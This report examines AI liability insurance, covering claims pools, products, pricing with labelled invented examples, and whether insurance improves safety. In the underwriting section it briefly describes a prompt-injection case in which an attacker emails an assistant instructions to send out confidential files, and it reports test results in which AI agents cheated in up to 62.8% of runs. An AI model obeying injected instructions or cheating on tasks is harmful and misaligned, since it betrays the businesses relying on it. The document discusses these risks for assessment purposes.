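Insurance executives also chair HLDI's board. CollisionWeek reports that the 2026 chair is Dawn Lee, the chief product and underwriting officer at PEMCO, a car insurer. Having an insurance executive as chair matters less if many competing companies share the cost, because no single one can threaten the budget. An AI pool that got half its money from one insurer or developer would be much more vulnerable to pressure from that funder, even if its staff were just as honest.

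A finding is good evidence of a research body's independence only if it is unwelcome to its funders. HLDI's result on phone bans disappointed safety campaigners but cost insurers nothing. Its antilock brake study is a stronger example because it embarrassed insurers, though it was also convenient for them. The Closed Claims Project's criticism of substandard care embarrassed its funder more. An AI claims pool would pass a similar test if it published evidence that a loss its members exclude is rare and cheap to cover, or that a safeguard they require doesn't work. The pool could make such publication more likely by announcing its studies in advance and letting its director, not its board, make the final decision to publish.

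Outside replication is the hardest condition to meet. It is best done with separate data, as when police records confirmed the benefit of automatic braking, but AI has no equivalent of police crash reports. Outside researchers would therefore need access to the pool itself, including the refused claims and the policies with no claims. They could run their analyses on the pool's computers and leave with only the results, much as the anesthesiologists worked in the insurers' own offices.

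## Pricing AI liability insurance

Insurers already sell affirmative AI coverage, although they have no pooled data on AI claims and little claims history of their own. They set premiums mainly from questionnaires, technical tests and judgement. Using those premiums to measure harm therefore requires knowing how much of the price is based on judgement.

### What the policies cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) lists 14 products that expressly cover AI losses. Managing general agents, which design, price and sell policies on behalf of insurers, dominate the market. The table shows six of the 14 products, plus a policy from the cyber insurance firm Cowbell that is due to go on sale in January 2027 (*Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

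| Seller | Main cover | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI vendor's guarantee of its model's performance | 2018 |
| Armilla | Claims over AI errors, harmful outputs and agents' mistakes | April 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Liability for AI agents, tied to an audit | 2025 |
| Coalition | AI-related losses within a cyber policy | 2025 |
| Testudo | Liability for generative AI | January 2026 |
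| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 |
| Cowbell | A business's own losses from AI agents, and claims against it | January 2027 |

Different events trigger these policies. Cowbell's policy applies to an "AI Incident", such as an agent acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output. It may pay to investigate the incident, correct the output, replace money the agent sent to the wrong place and defend the business against lawsuits.

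Armilla's cover can depend on a performance measure agreed in advance. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives the example of a purchasing agent that falls below its agreed accuracy and orders from the wrong suppliers. According to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a news report that Armilla reproduces, the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected.

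Suppose the agreed accuracy for a chatbot is 98%. A customer who loses money may have an insured claim if the chatbot gives wrong answers in 4% of conversations, but may have none if it does so in 2%. Claims under such a policy show how often systems fall short of their agreed accuracy, not how often they cause harm, so an analyst shouldn't add them to Cowbell's claims without allowing for the difference.

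Policies also differ in timing. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes Testudo's policy as claims-made, which means a claim falls under the policy in force when the claim is made. A claim made in 2028 over faulty software from 2026 would fall under the 2028 policy.

### Limits, exclusions and missing loss figures

Limits for AI liability insurance range from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer but no more than $5 million for any one model. AI cover inside a broader policy can be much smaller. In a report that Armilla reproduces, a broker said a $5 million policy might pay only $25,000 for AI-related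 liabilities.

Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when one model provider's failure affects many policyholders, and none that expressly covers employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. They worked from public statements, so the contracts may exclude more.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). This could remove much of the coverage a buyer expects, since several sellers advertise cover for hallucinations. It would also cause disputes because, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, it is often impossible to tell without proper logs whether the model or the customer's configuration caused an error.

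No loss record for AI liability policies appears to be public. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report their AI loss ratios (claims costs as a share of premiums), as US regulators already do for cyber insurance. A low ratio in the first few years would be hard to interpret because it could mean that AI causes little harm, that premiums are too high or that most claims haven't arrived yet.

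### How an insurer assesses an AI system

An underwriter first needs a description of the system and its permissions. Trout and colleagues would ask whether an agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how open-ended its work is. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, suggests asking who checks the output and what qualifications they have.

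The "rule of two" is a useful check on permissions. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches company files and sends replies has all three. An attacker could therefore email it instructions to send out confidential files.

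The insurer next reviews the customer's safeguards. Cowbell scores customers on observability, autonomy and governance (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). In one of Cowbell's hypothetical loss scenarios, a payments agent misreads which invoices have been approved and makes payments without human sign-off. A customer with that agent could truthfully say it has an approval process, so an insurer would learn more by asking whether the payment system itself would block an unapproved transfer.

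Trout and colleagues say that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. They would like to see logs of past incidents and figures for how often people overrule an AI agent. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in another survey said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

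Testing can reveal what a questionnaire misses. A performance evaluation measures how often the system fails in normal use. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, gives an idea of how bad a failure could be. When several agents work together, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others catch the error. Armilla (2026) says that each of its policies includes a certification of the AI system and that the company has drawn on more than 500 evaluations.

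The insurer can then set a deductible, a limit and a price. Limits matter more than usual here because they cap what the insurer pays if its forecast is wrong. If red teaming shows that an agent could transfer $3 million before anyone noticed, an insurer that is unsure how likely this is might cover only the first $500,000.

The assessment goes out of date when the customer changes the model, adds a tool or gives the agent more authority. Xu and colleagues suggest that insurers reassess the risk whenever the model is upgraded. Trout and colleagues propose repeating the tests about every quarter and giving customers time to fix problems before their terms change. Harbor, a startup, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

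### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

A certification standard could save each insurer from repeating this work. AIUC, Trout's employer, published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025 and revises it every quarter. To be certified, a company must have certain safeguards and its agent must reach minimum scores in quarterly tests.

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives, using hallucinations as an example. AIUC-1 prescribes measures such as filters that check whether a source supports an answer, and requires the agent to pass third-party tests. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends safeguards but doesn't require them. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has only a general control for invalid output. ISO 42001, an international management standard, doesn't mention hallucinations.

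AIUC-1 is therefore the most useful of the four for pricing, at least in principle. It is also the most burdensome, and its frequent revisions make certificates harder to compare. An agent certified in January may have passed easier tests than one certified in October, so a claims study would need to record which version each agent was certified under. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, which are the main source of accumulation risk.

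AIUC both writes this standard and sells the insurance. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports criticism that AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of specialist AI cover. Three of the people who wrote the comparison of the four standards, including Trout, work for AIUC. They disclose this, and say they judged all four on the same criteria and had their co-authors check the section for fairness.

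Selling insurance could discourage a company from certifying dangerous agents if it had to pay for the damage they caused. But Leung and colleagues describe AIUC as a managing general agent, a type of firm that typically earns commission while other insurers bear most of the losses. A lenient certification standard could then bring in more customers and commission for several years before the claims arrived.

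The conflict could also hurt customers after a loss. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer can refuse a claim over a lapse in compliance. If the standard changes every quarter, a business might fall out of compliance without realizing it, and a company with a stake in the insurance would have written the rule that the business broke.

Insurers have managed a similar conflict before. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Insurers no longer fund it, but its mark still influences what they will cover. AIUC-1 would be more credible if competing insurers used it and if AIUC's income fell when certified agents caused losses. It would gain the most credibility if AIUC published claim rates for certified and uncertified customers.

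### From expected loss to premium

The basic formula is:

premium = expected frequency × expected severity + loadings for uncertainty, accumulation risk and expenses

Frequency here means claims per policy per year. The uncertainty loading protects the insurer if its estimates are too low, and the accumulation loading covers the risk that many customers claim at once. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from the large insurer Chubb, says that AI increases severity, correlation and uncertainty, which would raise expected severity and both loadings.

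Trout and colleagues use a formula that multiplies expected loss by factors for the system's features, its industry and accumulation risk. Errors compound when multiplied, so if all three factors are 30% too high, the premium is 2.2 times what it should be (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3).

Suppose two shops use AI customer-service agents that answer questions and issue refunds. The first agent has no spending cap and needs no approval. The second can refund at most $20,000 a day, and a person must approve unusual refunds. All the figures below are invented.

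| | No safeguards | Cap and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 | 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 |
| Improper refunds | 0.05 × $120,000 = $6,000 | 0.025 × $20,000 = $500 |
| Expected loss | $7,000 | $1,500 |
| Uncertainty (50% of expected loss) | $3,500 | $750 |
| Accumulation risk | $600 | $600 |
| Expenses and profit | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Premium** | **$12,100** | **$3,850** |

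The accumulation loading is based on an assumed 1% chance each year that a faulty model update leads to a $40,000 claim from every customer. The expected cost is $400 per customer per year. The other $200 covers the cost of keeping capital available, since 2,000 such customers would claim $80 million in the same year.

The safeguards cut the premium by $8,250, or 68%. An engineer can confirm that the cap exists and works, but the rest of the calculation is judgement. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

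| Assumption | Range | Price difference between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Improper refund incidents per year without safeguards | 0.02 to 0.10 | $3,300 to $16,500 |
| Average cost of an incident without a cap | $60,000 to $240,000 | $3,750 to $17,250 |
| Share of incidents that approval prevents | 20% to 80% | $7,800 to $8,700 |
| Uncertainty loading | 25% to 100% | $6,875 to $11,000 |

If all four assumptions change together, the difference could range from $1,100 to $47,200. The effect of human approval is probably the hardest to estimate, but it hardly matters to the price because the cap has already removed most of the cost. The cap itself rests on the unstated assumption that somebody notices the problem within a day. If an incident lasted three days, it would cost $60,000, and the second agent's premium would rise from $3,850 to $5,350.

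Claims data would narrow the range. If 1,000 customers without safeguards had 50 improper refund incidents in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency would be about 0.037 to 0.066. With the other assumptions unchanged, the price difference would be between about $6,100 and $10,900. Until it has such data, an insurer would probably offer less than the 68% discount in the example. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections.

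### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose using test results to estimate claim frequency until there are enough claims. They argue that tests have an advantage over claims because they measure the current version of the customer's own system instead of an industry average. Armilla already prices this way. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), Armilla's chief executive says the company can project the probability of a model failing.

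However, an insurer needs claims data or judgement to turn a test's failure rate into an expected number of claims. Suppose the agent without safeguards has 200,000 conversations a year, and tests suggest that it issues an improper refund in 0.1% of them. That makes 200 improper refunds a year, nearly all too small for an insurance claim. To arrive at 0.05 claims a year, the insurer must assume that one improper refund in 4,000 leads to a large loss.

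Tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent passes 1,000 test conversations without an improper refund, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. At 200,000 conversations a year, that would still allow up to 600 improper refunds.

Tests can distinguish between AI systems. In results that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026, AI agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

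Small differences between scores mean much less. Suppose a test has 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for a gap of three percentage points between two models.

An insurer might reasonably refuse to cover an agent built on a model that cheats in half of its test runs. Setting a discount for less cheating is harder, because an insurer wouldn't expect a model that cheats 80 times as often as another to cause 80 times the losses. If cheating accounted for 10% of an agent's expected loss, eliminating it would justify cutting the part of the premium that covers expected losses by a tenth.

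A score would first have to describe the system the customer uses rather than just the underlying model, because a business adds its own instructions, tools and safeguards. Trout and colleagues say that two systems built on the same model can fail in radically different ways, and they consider general benchmarks more useful for sorting applicants than for pricing a particular deployment. The insurer should also use some tests that developers haven't seen and so can't train a model to pass.

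Most importantly, customers with better scores would have to make fewer claims, after adjusting for how much they use AI and what they use it for. Insurers once gave discounts for antilock brakes, which had done well on test tracks, but withdrew the discounts after claims hardly changed. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 20% difference in claims between customers with good and bad scores would take about 630 claims.

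Tests therefore can't replace claims at the start, but they could later. If scores predicted claims across several model versions, an insurer could use them to price a new version that had no claims yet. It would need to keep checking that scores still predicted claims, because developers have more reason to train for a test once it affects premiums. The discount should apply only to the parts of the premium that depend on the score. For the agent without safeguards, 20% lower expected losses would reduce the premium by $2,100, or 17%.

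### Pricing from an agent's activity

Xu and colleagues propose pricing insurance from traces, the logs of what an agent did during each task. Their method scores every action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened and how clearly the agent caused it. Reversibility matters most, because an action that changes nothing scores zero even if it looks risky on the other factors.

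In their worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a live database. It takes ten actions. Six are searches or reads before it has changed anything, and nearly all of the risk comes from the ninth, the database update. The method gives the task a 22.1% chance of causing a loss and puts the amount at stake at $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is about $18,327. The premium is:

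1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

That is the premium for a single task. Xu and colleagues assume that a human review costs a coding customer $80, so having someone check the update first would make far more sense. Their method would stop the agent at that point.

The premium depends heavily on the weight given to the worst outcomes, which is 0.3 here. With a weight of 1, the premium would be about $25,150. In the simulations, premiums covered claims and administrative costs 23.8% of the time with a weight of 0.3 and 79.8% of the time with a weight of 1, but the higher weight also led fewer customers to buy insurance.

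The losses are assumptions too. Xu and colleagues assumed an average value for the assets that each type of customer's agents can affect: $2,000 for a business whose agents mostly look things up, $12,000 for customer support, $35,000 for a software company and $250,000 for financial operations. They adjusted the size of losses to fit public incidents. The 22.1% comes from a formula that, at its default settings, gives a 4.7% chance of loss to an agent that has only read files.

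Experts reviewed 300 of the method's labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The experts fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest.

The method's results on real activity are more modest than its simulated pricing results. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, its risk score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained directly on the sequence of actions did so 68% of the time, but Xu and colleagues prefer their score because a customer or claims adjuster can see the reasons for it.

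Even a 64% success rate could be useful to an insurer that has nothing better, and the insurer can easily improve the asset values by asking each customer what its agents can access. The chance that a failure becomes a claim is harder to estimate. An insurer could start by keeping the traces of every insured task, including those that ended without a loss, and comparing them with later claims.

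## Whether insurance makes AI deployment safer

An insurance discount for safeguards makes AI safer only if it leads some customers to add them, rather than just lowering premiums for businesses that already had them. Insurance can also increase harm through moral hazard, since a business may take less care once an insurer pays for its mistakes. Deployment is therefore safer only if a given amount of AI use causes less harm with insurance than under legal liability alone, including any harm from moral hazard.

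Insurance might also lead businesses to use more AI. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed AI projects for fear of errors, and over 90% wanted insurance for AI risks. If insurance cut the harm per task by 20% but led to 50% more tasks, total harm would rise by 20%. The benefits of the extra tasks might outweigh the added harm, but a regulator would want to know how insurance changed both the harm per task and the number of tasks.

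### When insurance can reduce harm

Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage to strangers. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 6%. The safeguard would prevent an average of $40,000 of harm a year, so it is worth having. The table shows whether two companies would buy it, one that could pay the $1 million and one with only $500,000 to lose.

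| Company | Insurance | Buys the safeguard? | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | None | Yes | $60,000 |
| Can pay in full | Same premium for everyone | No | $100,000 |
| Can pay in full | $40,000 discount for the safeguard | Yes | $60,000 |
| Has only $500,000 | None | No | $100,000 |
| Has only $500,000 | Same premium for everyone | No | $100,000 |
| Has only $500,000 | $40,000 discount for the safeguard | Yes | $60,000 |

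Insurance with a discount is better than liability alone only for the poorer company. Without insurance, buying the safeguard would save that company an average of $20,000 a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it. For the richer company, the discount only undoes the harm that insurance without it would cause.

But the poorer company wouldn't choose to insure, because the discounted premium and the safeguard would cost it $90,000 a year, while going uninsured would cost it an average of $50,000. Cases like this are the standard argument for compulsory insurance.

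### The tools insurers have

In *Outsourcing regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments, because insurers have better information and competition rewards them for using it. An insurer that requires cheap, effective precautions can charge less and win customers. The table lists the tools Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, with an invented example of each for AI agents.

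| Tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Premiums that vary with risk | A lower price if the agent has a spending cap |
| Deductibles and copayments | The business pays the first $50,000 of any loss |
| Refusal to insure | No cover for an agent that can delete backups |
| Coaching | Advice on which actions a person should approve |
| Private safety codes | The agent must pass an audit before cover starts |
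| Safety research | Tests of which safeguards prevent data loss |
| Influencing government regulation | Lobbying for compulsory activity logs |
| Managing claims | Checking the logs before paying |
| Limiting a loss after it happens | Sending engineers to shut the agent down |
| Exclusions | No payment if staff switched off the approval step |
| Underwriting after a claim | Checking whether the customer described its safeguards accurately |

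The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against this view in 2022, saying that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. A deductible, for instance, is a part of the loss that the insurer doesn't cover, so it can't make a business more careful than it would be with no insurance.

They also argue that competition discourages insurers from making customers safer. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 fixing a customer's AI system, and the fix cuts expected claims by $4,000 a year. The insurer needs to keep the customer at the old price for two and a half years to recover the $10,000, but a competitor can offer a lower price at the next renewal.

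A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, by helping its customers avoid legal responsibility. Trout cites research by Talesh, who found that employment practices insurers mainly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits, not on running a healthier workplace. An insurer of AI systems could do the same by recommending disclaimers when better testing would protect more people.

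### Trout's framework

Trout accepts much of this criticism but thinks insurance can still reduce harm in some circumstances. The first step in his 2025 framework is to identify what already makes people take too little care, as with the company that has only $500,000. The second is to judge whether an insurer is likely to correct the problem. The table applies the first step to two kinds of policyholder. The judgements about small businesses are rough because Trout concentrates on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

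| Reason for too little care | Small business using AI agents | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| It can't pay for the harm | Often | Possible for start-ups after a catastrophe |
| It is racing competitors | Sometimes | Strongly |
| Rivals benefit from its safety research | Hardly, as it does little research | Strongly |
| Rivals share the damage to its reputation | Weakly | Strongly |
| It expects a government rescue | No | Perhaps |
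| It underestimates rare disasters | Probably | Probably |

The second step depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurers put more effort into one large policy than into many small ones with the same total limit. They can learn about small losses from claims, but they have to study a possible catastrophe before it happens. Specialist insurers tend to prevent losses better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record. An insurer with most of the market also keeps more of the benefit of its safety work. For example, making one house fire-resistant may also reduce the insurer's claims from neighbouring houses.

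Insurance could help small businesses that can't pay for the harm they cause or don't know which safeguards they need. But their losses are mostly small and frequent, and dissatisfied customers already give them a reason to fix visible faults. Insurers can also spend little on each policy. If an engineer's visit cost $1,500, it would take nearly two-fifths of the $3,850 premium in the earlier example of a shop's customer-service agent. Automatic checks are more realistic. For example, an insurer could confirm through the agent's platform that a spending cap is on.

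Trout sees much more potential in insuring frontier developers. Legal liability makes a developer pay for harm but doesn't reward it for research that makes its rivals' systems safer, a limit that a post from the Institute for Law & AI also stresses. One insurer covering the whole industry could pay for that research and benefit from all of it.

Trout doesn't think developers' inability to pay is the main problem. He argues that a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, would not have bankrupted Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon on 2025 figures, though it could have bankrupted several start-ups. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

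If he is right, premiums alone probably wouldn't change their behaviour either. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, according to an estimate Trout cites, so the premium would have been at most 4% of that spending, and a 25% discount at most 1%.

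Insurers would have far more influence if the law required coverage and they could refuse to provide it. They would then be doing the work of a licensing agency, and the case for this arrangement would depend on whether they could inspect AI companies better than a government agency could.

### Safer customers or changed behaviour?

The clearest evidence that insurers can change behaviour comes from drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Trout reports a US study by Jin and Vasserman in which safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up then became 30% safer.

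Suppose the drivers who signed up would have had 20% fewer crashes than the others anyway. With the 30% reduction from monitoring, their crash rate would be 56% of the others' (0.8 × 0.7). A simple comparison would show 44% fewer crashes, but only the 30% reduction would come from changed behaviour. A study of businesses that let an insurer read their AI agents' logs would also need to separate the effect of monitoring from differences that already existed between the businesses.

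Jin and Vasserman's result doesn't show that insured drivers are safer than uninsured ones, because all the drivers had insurance, whether or not they were monitored. Cohen and Dehejia, whom Trout also cites, found strong evidence that car insurance makes people drive less carefully. Monitoring may only reverse some of that effect.

Pollution insurance is a closer comparison for AI liability, since the victims are usually strangers. According to Trout, cover for small, frequent pollution has sometimes increased it and at best reduced it slightly, while cover for large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced them. This fits his view that insurance helps most with rare, severe accidents. But at least one of the studies of frequent pollution comes from China, so differences between countries may explain part of the contrast.

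Some of the best-known successes are harder to interpret. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with much of the 50% fall in US workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers liable. But there is no comparison group, and machinery and the mix of jobs also changed over those two decades.

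IIHS has influenced car design without relying much on premiums, because manufacturers want good crash ratings. Twenty carmakers also promised IIHS and NHTSA in 2016 to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. The feature was already spreading, so its later adoption doesn't show how much the promise sped it up. A better test would compare it with similar features that carmakers had made no promise about.

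Unlike insurance, ratings like these create no moral hazard, because they don't pay for anyone's losses. Insurers could fund similar ratings for AI agents even if they sold no AI insurance. The ratings would still have to measure the right thing, and insurers misjudged what that was when they gave discounts for antilock brakes.

### The argument from cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers never did this and that AI insurance will fail for the same reasons.

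Schwarcz and Wolff mainly argue that most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry because judging its security is difficult and expensive. The questionnaires insurers use instead can miss important gaps, such as old accounts without multi-factor authentication. If better security doesn't lower the premium, the premium gives companies no reason to improve it. They expect AI systems to be even harder to assess.

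They also argue that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because criminals adapt. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to large price rises. AI accidents don't always involve an adversary, but data from old claims about them also goes out of date quickly.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. He also points out that testing a live AI system is cheap compared with testing a nuclear plant.

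Insurers can require a security control without reducing breaches. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. Companies had other reasons to adopt it, including the attacks themselves. There doesn't seem to be a published study that isolates the effect of insurers' requirements on either adoption or breaches.

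Insurers' profits don't show whether insurance makes AI deployment safer. Trout notes that claims cost cyber insurers only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion of insured losses. He takes this as evidence that insurers price the total risk fairly well, but acknowledges that it is little evidence of how well they price individual companies' risk. Insurers can also lower this ratio without improving safety, by raising premiums. If claims stay at $70 million and an insurer's total premiums rise from $100 million to $200 million, the ratio falls from 70% to 35%.

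His other reply is that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity. A company that pays more as it deploys more AI has a reason to deploy less, even if the insurer can't tell how careful it is. But this works only if the premium depends on AI use. If the premium is based on revenue, a company could give its agents access to twice as many bank accounts without paying more.

Trout shares Schwarcz and Wolff's concern about lawyers limiting forensic reports after breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people. Legal costs were nearly half of the total for these three items, so insurers have an incentive to reduce them even if doing so doesn't make anyone's data safer.

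The two sides are closest on what governments should do now. Both want companies to report incidents, and neither expects insurers to produce good data on their own. They disagree about whether insurance could do much to improve safety once companies report incidents. On current evidence, Schwarcz and Wolff have the better case about ordinary AI policies with crude premiums, but their argument is weaker when applied to insurers that can test agents and require specific controls.

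### Catastrophes and self-insurance

Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes, but these are the harms insurers are least willing to cover. He reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for lawsuits over much smaller harms. A large developer can instead use a captive, an insurance company it owns that insures only its owner. Google and Microsoft already have captives.

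A captive insurer is not an independent check on its owner. Any high premium it charges stays within the same group of companies, and it is unlikely to refuse cover for a product that its owner wants to release. Smaller developers couldn't easily set up their own captives, so a law that required insurance but allowed captives could put them at a disadvantage.

Trout would therefore require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, and only against named catastrophes. The table compares his proposal with a broader requirement that he thinks would do little good.

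| | Broad requirement | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | Many, including small accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Not allowed for the named risks |
| Captives that insure only their owner | Allowed | Barred |
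| Expected effect on insurers | They wait for claims to come in | They study the risk and inspect developers beforehand |

Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer such large policies. Governments could therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members. If the developers refused, governments could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the normal market won't cover. He expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents, so the threat of it might persuade developers to cooperate.

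Trout's employer could benefit from compulsory cover, although he says he finished this research before joining it.

His model for the mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear operators own. To buy its insurance, an operator must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, whose findings affect premiums. Operators have a strong reason to watch one another, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them.

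That shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both began to emerge. Trout reports that other nuclear operators pressed them to settle out of court. Members of an AI mutual might likewise want to keep an embarrassing failure private. The nuclear inspection body also sometimes relied on the government, and once had a company's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

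An AI mutual would have fewer members to share losses. If five developers split a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, so each would have a good reason to inspect the others. But the others would be direct competitors, and US antitrust law would prevent the mutual from arbitrarily excluding one of them.

When companies have to pay may also matter. Since 1975, US nuclear operators have had to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they pay only after it happens. They did not create a mutual insurer or an effective inspection body until after Three Mile Island. Trout infers that companies respond more to premiums they must pay in advance. But the accident would also have changed their attitude, so it is unclear from this history how much the timing of payment mattered.

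### Losses too large for insurers

Only a government can pay for losses above some amount. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A government backstop, which pays losses above what insurers have agreed to cover, could prevent some of that disruption.

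A government backstop creates moral hazard if it is free or costs everyone the same. The US terrorism insurance programme collects roughly flat charges, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than comparable schemes in other countries did. He would prefer governments to charge each AI developer according to its risk, but admits that they struggle to do this, as the US flood insurance programme has shown. Cyber insurers have also asked for a backstop, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that it is still unclear which losses would qualify and what the government should ask for in return.

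Liability gives a company no reason to take extra care to prevent damage beyond what its assets and insurance can cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* illustrates this with an AI system that kills a million people, and proposes punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the company. A bankrupt company couldn't pay those either, so they could help only if courts imposed them for smaller accidents that pointed to a larger danger.

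### Would private regulation displace the public kind?

Trout answers three general objections to his proposal, including that insurers can't price such unfamiliar risks. He agrees that this is difficult, but replies that a government agency would have the same problem, and that insurers can require safeguards even when they can't calculate the right discount for them.

Another concern is that insurers would lobby against new liability for AI developers. Trout responds that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and that a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. That history is only partly reassuring, because an AI mutual would belong to the developers it insures, and both would have an interest in limiting liability.

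The objection that private regulation could leave governments without their own expertise seems more serious. Trout points out that insurers have sometimes prepared the way for public rules, as they did with airbags, and that the threat of government action can keep private regulators honest. But that threat is credible only if the government has people who understand AI well enough to carry it out. Trout acknowledges that the subject needs its own paper.

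### What current laws and bills would change

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. The next year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards but limits penalties to $1 million per violation (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). A fine of that size is small for a frontier developer, though the reports could help insurers. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

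The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This liability would give developers more to insure against. Its effect on safety would depend partly on whether victims had to prove negligence.

Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every frontier developer could reduce its payments by keeping the industry's standards low. It would want the worst developer to catch up, but might resist a new safeguard that made all the others look negligent. If developers were liable regardless of fault, the insurer would save more by preventing accidents. Trout therefore favours this kind of liability for a narrow set of catastrophes.

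Insurers are withdrawing cover for AI damage. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from business policies, and calls this regulation "by withdrawal". These exclusions might slow risky deployments, since many businesses won't do what they can't insure. A business that deploys AI without cover has more reason to be careful, provided it can pay for the harm, but its insurer no longer has any reason to help it prevent that harm.

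### A study that could settle part of the question

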